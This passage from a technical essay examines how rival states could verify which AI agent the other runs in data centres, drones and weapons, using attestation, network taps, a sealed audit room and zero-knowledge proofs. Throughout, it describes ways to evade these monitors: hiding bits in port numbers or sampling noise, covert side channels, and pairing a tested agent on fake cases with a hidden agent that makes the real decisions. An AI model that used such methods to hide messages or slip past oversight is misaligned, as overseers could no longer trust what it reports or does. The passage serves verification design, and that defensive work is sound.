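From outside, B can't tell a server that failed after a patch from one that A has withdrawn to run a different agent. An agreement would have to allow some servers to miss a check. If it allowed four at a time, A could keep four servers permanently "under repair" and use them for something else. B could limit this by requiring each server to report again within a few days and by including recently repaired servers in the next sample.

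Software on classified networks tends to change slowly outside emergencies. A researcher named Kahn told Scientific American that installing even Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months. A's servers could therefore run old firmware with known flaws for long periods and then receive an urgent patch within hours. The old firmware may fall below the minimum version in the agreement, and the urgent patch won't match any approved hash.

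Reporting a patch can be dangerous for A. Patching all 64 servers at eight a day takes eight days, and a report at the end of the third day would show B that 40 servers still had the flaw. A would want to withhold the details until the work was finished. A daily commitment would allow this, because B would hold a fixed record of each day's state but could read it only after the last server was patched.

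A and B could agree that A may make emergency patches before explaining them, as long as the weights, prompts, tools, permissions and filters stay the same. A would commit to the new manifest on the day of the patch and show B's experts the changed source code within, say, two weeks. Until then, B would have only A's word that the patch was harmless. A could use the rule to run altered control code for two weeks at a time, so the agreement would need to limit how often A could invoke it.

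### Agents in vehicles and weapons

An agent is harder to verify in a moving vehicle than in a data centre. If A installs one in a submarine, an armoured vehicle or a drone, inspectors cannot visit it on patrol, and answering B's challenge by radio could give away the vehicle's position. The onboard computer may also be too small to hold a terabyte of weights. A smaller version of the model would be a different configuration and would need its own test.

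OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon avoids this case by excluding edge devices, which run the model locally rather than in a data centre. Microsoft advises that an edge system should postpone risky AI operations if its hardware cannot provide acceptable evidence. Postponement may suit a factory, but A would not accept a weapon that stopped working in combat because a certificate expired.

Mittelsteadt proposes inspecting only the parts of a weapon relevant to the agreement. Inspectors would examine the code in a "verification zone", such as the subsystem that fires the weapon, and trace where its commands come from. The rest would stay secret in a "quarantine zone", where inspectors would assume that AI might be in control. If the firing system accepted commands only from a human operator's controls, inspectors would not need to know which model steered the vehicle. They could keep a hash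 of the code for later comparison.

This would work for a rule that a human must approve each use of force. It wouldn't show that A's drones ran the agent B had tested, because the agent would be in the quarantine zone. To show that, A would have to either load the agent at a depot with B's inspectors present and seal the computer, or have each drone store signed reports for inspectors to read after it returned.

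Inspectors could then sample the fleet. If A had altered 50 of 1,000 drones, a random check of 20 would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one. This holds only if every drone is equally likely to be picked, but A could keep the altered ones on missions, and some drones never come back. A's soldiers might also be able to load new software in the field a few minutes after an inspection. B could rely on the seals to reveal this only if it got the drones back to examine.

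## Checking the configuration without a chip both sides trust

Every check described so far depends on a chip that at least one of the two states has reason to distrust. Cankaya, a researcher at MIRI, recommends that rivals largely give up looking for a processor they can both trust. Researchers have built a hardware back door by changing only the chemical impurities in parts of a chip. This leaves the circuit layout unchanged, so inspectors who took the chip apart would probably miss it, even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust, and in Cankaya's account they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. A chip that simple could sign measurements, but a much more complex processor would have to supply them.

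In Cankaya's alternative, each state trusts only its own computers. Data passes between the two states' computers through optical parts simple enough for both states to inspect, such as a splitter, which uses two fused glass fibres to copy a light signal.

The system is meant for an opponent that wants to cheat without getting caught. It deters such an opponent if

q × C > G

where q is the chance of detection, C is the cost of getting caught, and G is the expected gain from cheating. A state on the brink of war might not care much about C.

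### From copied traffic to a sealed audit room

In A's data centre, the system would work roughly like this:

1. A connects its servers to the rest of its classified network only through links with a tap, a device that copies traffic. One tapped unit can contain a few hundred accelerators, so A's 512 might need only a couple of units.
2. B's tap hashes the traffic in fixed groups of packets, the small pieces in which networks send data. Its circuits can't be reprogrammed and don't interpret what passes through.
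3. Only the hashes go to B. A splitter gives A a copy, so A can recompute them and confirm that nothing else is leaving. A's equipment then sends the hashes on with new timing, which removes any message hidden in the light signal. Another splitter lets B's tap check that A has not altered them.
4. A keeps the original traffic and a log of which model and settings produced each answer.
5. Later, B picks some of the hashes at random. Its request enters a sealed, air-gapped room in A's building through a one-way link.
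6. A brings the matching traffic into the room, along with the weights, scaffold and settings. Computers in the room hash the traffic and compare it with B's hashes. They can also compare the configuration with the manifest from the test site.
7. The computers run the recorded inputs through that configuration and compare the outputs with the recorded ones.
8. At least three computers do this work: one that A trusts, one that B trusts and one from a third party. A verdict leaves the room only if they all agree.

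If A can't produce traffic that matches a hash, it fails the check. If re-execution gives a different output, the two states would follow the procedure they agreed on for mismatches.

B doesn't have to trust the fast accelerators that re-run the agent, because a small device of B's own compares their output with the recorded output. The device gives the accelerators the inputs but withholds the recorded output, so a doctored accelerator can't copy it to fake a match.

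This approach covers a gap in attestation because A has to explain everything that leaves the servers. If an undeclared second agent sent orders, A could not explain their hashes with the tested configuration.

Re-execution can miss a changed scaffold. Suppose A adds a sentence to the system prompt that matters only when a case involves a particular border region. In other cases the agent may give the same short answer as before, and re-execution will find nothing wrong. Cankaya suggests also recording some of the model's intermediate values, which a changed prompt would alter even when the answer stays the same.

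B's chance of catching an altered version also depends on how many decisions it checks. If the agent makes 10,000 decisions a day and an altered version makes ten of them, 300 random checks have a 26% chance of including at least one of the ten, and 3,000 checks have a 97% chance. Sampling is mainly useful in very large data centres. At A's scale, one server with eight accelerators could probably re-run the whole day's decisions.

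### Devices on the cables

Cankaya's system builds on a design that Cankaya and colleagues published in April 2026 through the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. In that design, a gateway would hash everything that enters or leaves a data centre. Baker and colleagues had earlier proposed using monitoring devices that are separate from the AI chips, including taps on the cables that connect the chips, and sensors that detect physical signs such as power use.

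| Device | Where it sits | What it records | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tap in Cankaya's system | On the link into each group of servers | Hashes of requests, answers and all other traffic | A design, and commercial taps for other purposes |
| Oxford gateway | Where the data centre's network meets the outside world | Hashes of all traffic in and out | A design and a slow software simulation |
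| Baker and colleagues' taps | On the cables between AI chips | Data the chips exchange while computing | A proposal; the firm Amodo Design is studying whether splitters work at these speeds |
| Baker and colleagues' sensors | Near the chips or their power supply | Physical signs of activity | Ordinary power meters, which can't identify a model |

The gateway also removes hidden messages from the traffic. Each connection has a port number that the sender can choose freely, so A's servers could use port 5000 to mean 0 and port 5001 to mean 1. The gateway overwrites such fields with random numbers. To generate them, each state's device commits to a number, then both devices reveal their numbers and combine them, so neither state can control the result. The gateway also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule.

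Storing the evidence is cheap. For a data centre with 100,000 GPUs, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the hard drives to store a year of traffic would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. On the same assumptions, A's agent would produce about two gigabytes a day if it made 10,000 decisions a day of 1,000 tokens each.

Nobody has built the gateway. The software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits. Researchers at Rice University have built a device that cleans traffic at that speed, but its users have to trust whoever runs it. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could produce a demonstration in a few months.

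The gateway can detect the results of hidden work as they leave, but not the work itself. The results may also leave by another route, such as faint radio signals or fluctuations on the power line. Cankaya considers it realistic to limit such channels to less than a kilobit a second, but not to close them completely. That limit would stop anyone from copying out a large model, but it would be much less effective against a hidden military agent, which could send ten 100-bit orders in a second.

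B could also look for a hidden agent in the servers' memory. A device requests a randomly chosen piece of stored data and times the reply. A server's own memory responds in about 100 nanoseconds, but fetching the data from another server takes one or two microseconds. B could fill the memory with random data and test it this way to confirm that no room was left for another model. This would take tens of minutes for working memory and hours for disks, and A's agent could not run in the meantime. Amodo Design has done initial experiments with wiping memory, but Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe on a data centre's network can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

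### Why the same model can give different answers

Re-execution is not simple, because a model can give different outputs for the same input. Computers round their results, so the order of a calculation can change the answer. For example, a computer that keeps three digits adds 0.4 to 100 and gets 100, then adds 0.4 again and still gets 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

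A GPU may add numbers in a different order depending on its type, its software and how many requests it handles at once. The order can slightly change the result. If two words are almost equally likely to come next, that small change can alter which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer depends on that word.

One way to deal with this is to set a statistical threshold. In *DiFR* (2025), by Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, the verifier recomputes each output with the declared weights, number format, sampling settings and random seed, then uses a hypothesis test to decide whether the differences are larger than harmless rounding would explain. *TOPLOC* stores a compact record of the model's internal values, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. In the paper's experiments, it detected every change to the model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms, even across different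 types of GPU.

A threshold still leaves some room for cheating. Cankaya and colleagues cite an experiment by Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with about 30 billion weights. At a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, the check limited a cheater to hiding less than 0.5% of the information that unchecked outputs could carry, or about 0.1 bits per token. That would still be enough to smuggle a terabyte of weights out of a fully used cluster of 200,000 GPUs in under three days.

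A's agent produces far fewer tokens, but it would also need to hide less information. Ten million tokens a day could carry a million hidden bits, enough for 10,000 secret orders of 100 bits each. If the same false-alarm rate applied to each of the agent's 10,000 daily decisions, B would wrongly suspect A about once a day.

An exact match would avoid both problems. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that two widely used inference engines already give repeatable results without slower settings, as long as they avoid operations whose order varies from run to run. The checker has to know the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the chips divided the work, and the batch size (the number of requests processed together). Of these, only the batch size changes while the system is running, so A would have to log it.

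Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of several NVIDIA GPU types in software, so the audit room would not need the same chips as A's servers. Exact re-execution could also expose an extra request that A had secretly added to a batch, because the batch size can affect the rounding. The program is a proof of concept that Cankaya demonstrated on a model with four billion weights. A's model is 250 times as large, and nobody has optimised the program for speed.

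### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof lets A convince B that a calculation is correct without showing B the secret numbers in it. For a language model, the statement to prove has the form

y = F(W, x, r)

where F is the published procedure for running the model, W stands for the secret weights, x is the input, r is the random seed and y is the output. The proof ties W to a commitment that A made earlier, so A can't substitute other weights. If B accepts the proof, it knows that the committed weights give y for this input and seed. A would want to keep x and y secret too, so the proof would have to refer to the hashes from B's taps.

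Cankaya treats such proofs as a possible replacement for the sealed room. They now take much less computation to produce, and the largest advance came in November 2026 with Anthropic's FlashProve. According to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), these proofs could become one of the tools for checking compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) describes a competing system and compares it with FlashProve.

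| System | Model | Time on one GPU | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama-2, 13 billion weights | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion weights, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 9 seconds for 1,024 tokens, averaged over a batch | Yes |

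The three systems ran on different GPUs, so the times are only roughly comparable. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. A FlashProve proof takes 70 to 95 times as long, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

If FlashProve's proving time grew in proportion to the number of weights used per token, a 1,024-token proof for A's trillion-weight agent would take about ten minutes on one H100. Two H100s could then prove 300 decisions a day, and about 66 could prove all 10,000, which a state could afford. However, this estimate assumes the agent's instructions, evidence and answer fit into 1,024 tokens, which is short for an agent. By default, a FlashProve proof also checks only one token, the most likely next one.

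Sable covers a whole answer, including the random choice of words, but its proofs leak information about the model's weights. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights. At 300 proofs a day, B would have A's model in about two months.

Both systems prove calculations done in whole numbers, but models normally run on rounded decimals. A would therefore have to deploy a whole-number version of its agent, and B would have to test that version. Its outputs can differ greatly from the original's. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same most likely next word as the original in only 86.3% of cases.

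*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to avoid this by proving random samples of the original calculation, within limits that allow for normal rounding. In trials with five models, these limits rejected none of about 3.8 million honest results. The design also commits the operator to hidden prompts and the sampling rule, so it would detect some changes to the scaffold. But with the default settings, an operator could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. Limiting the skipped share to 10% would make each proof take about 6.6 times as much work. The largest model for which Song reports a complete proof time has only 0.6 billion weights, and its proof took 450 seconds.

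*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives up more certainty for speed. Its prover commits to the whole calculation in 5.8 milliseconds and then opens a few randomly chosen paths through the model. Each proof contains the weights along those paths, which A would not want to give to B.

Agents need proofs that cover more than one call to a model. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) proved a complete run of a coding assistant in 99.74 seconds, and the proof took 0.28 seconds to check. A proof for A's agent would also have to cover the tools, permissions and filters, but even then it could not show that the information a tool returned was true.

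FlashProve and Sable rely on hash functions, so the recent doubts about elliptic-curve signatures do not affect them directly.

### Comparison with attestation

| | Attestation | Oxford gateway alone | Taps and re-execution | Taps and zero-knowledge proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What B has to trust | The chip, its maker, and that A can't extract the keys | Its own hashing device, and that no other link exists | Its own computers, the taps and the physical monitoring | The proof system, the taps and the physical monitoring |
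| What A discloses to B | Hardware and software details | Hashes and the amount of traffic | Hashes and verdicts, while A's secrets enter a room with B's computer | Hashes, proofs and usually the model's architecture |
| Access to A's building | None, if couriers carry the reports | A device at the network boundary and checks for hidden links | Taps, monitoring and a sealed room | Taps and monitoring |
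| Readiness in late 2026 | In commercial use, but weak against the machine's owner | Design and simulation | Many of the parts exist, but no complete system | Prototypes for large models, but no link to taps |
| Detects changed weights | Yes, if the server hashes them as it loads them | No, but it keeps evidence for later checks | Yes, if the change affects a sampled output or recorded internal values | Yes, for each output that A has to prove |
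| Detects a changed scaffold | Yes, if the manifest covers the changed part | No, but it keeps evidence for later checks | Only if the change affects what B samples | Only for the parts that the proof covers |

People who favour TEEs can point out that companies already pay to build and test them. The Oxford gateway has had no such testing, and its first working version would probably have serious flaws too. A state that wanted an agreement next year could buy servers with TEEs now.

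Commercial demand does little to protect TEEs from a state that owns the servers. Network taps also have paying customers. The German stock exchange uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp its traffic, and financial regulators expect some traders to hide what they do. The shared audit room and the devices that stop hidden messages still lack a market.

A and B could also use both approaches. Attestation would check the whole configuration on every server, and re-execution would check whether that configuration produced the outputs that left the building. To cheat, A would then have to forge the chips' reports and also explain the recorded traffic.

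### Monitors inside a classified building

A would find the physical requirements of Cankaya's system hardest to accept. Cameras, sensors or guards would have to watch the site continuously. Someone would record who went in and which machines they touched, and B would use sensors to detect suspicious radio signals and sounds. This would be expensive and intrusive at a commercial data centre. A's secrecy laws might forbid it at a classified one, where A would also suspect that every sensor was being used to spy.

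The sealed room would be worse for A, because B's computer would process the agent's weights, prompts and past orders there. Cankaya acknowledges that a leak of even a few bits from this room could matter. B could design its computer to leak one bit by failing, so the two states would need to agree on how many failures to tolerate. The room might hold only three racks of equipment, which would make it easier to guard than the whole data centre. But A would need a room at every monitored site, or a safe way to move its secrets to a shared room.

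With zero-knowledge proofs, A could do without the room and send the proofs out by courier. A FlashProve proof is about 18.8 megabytes, so it would have to travel on a disk instead of on paper. The proof also contains random numbers, in which a doctored chip could hide messages. B would still need taps inside the building, because without them A could run the tested agent on invented cases, produce valid proofs for those answers, and let a different agent make the real decisions.
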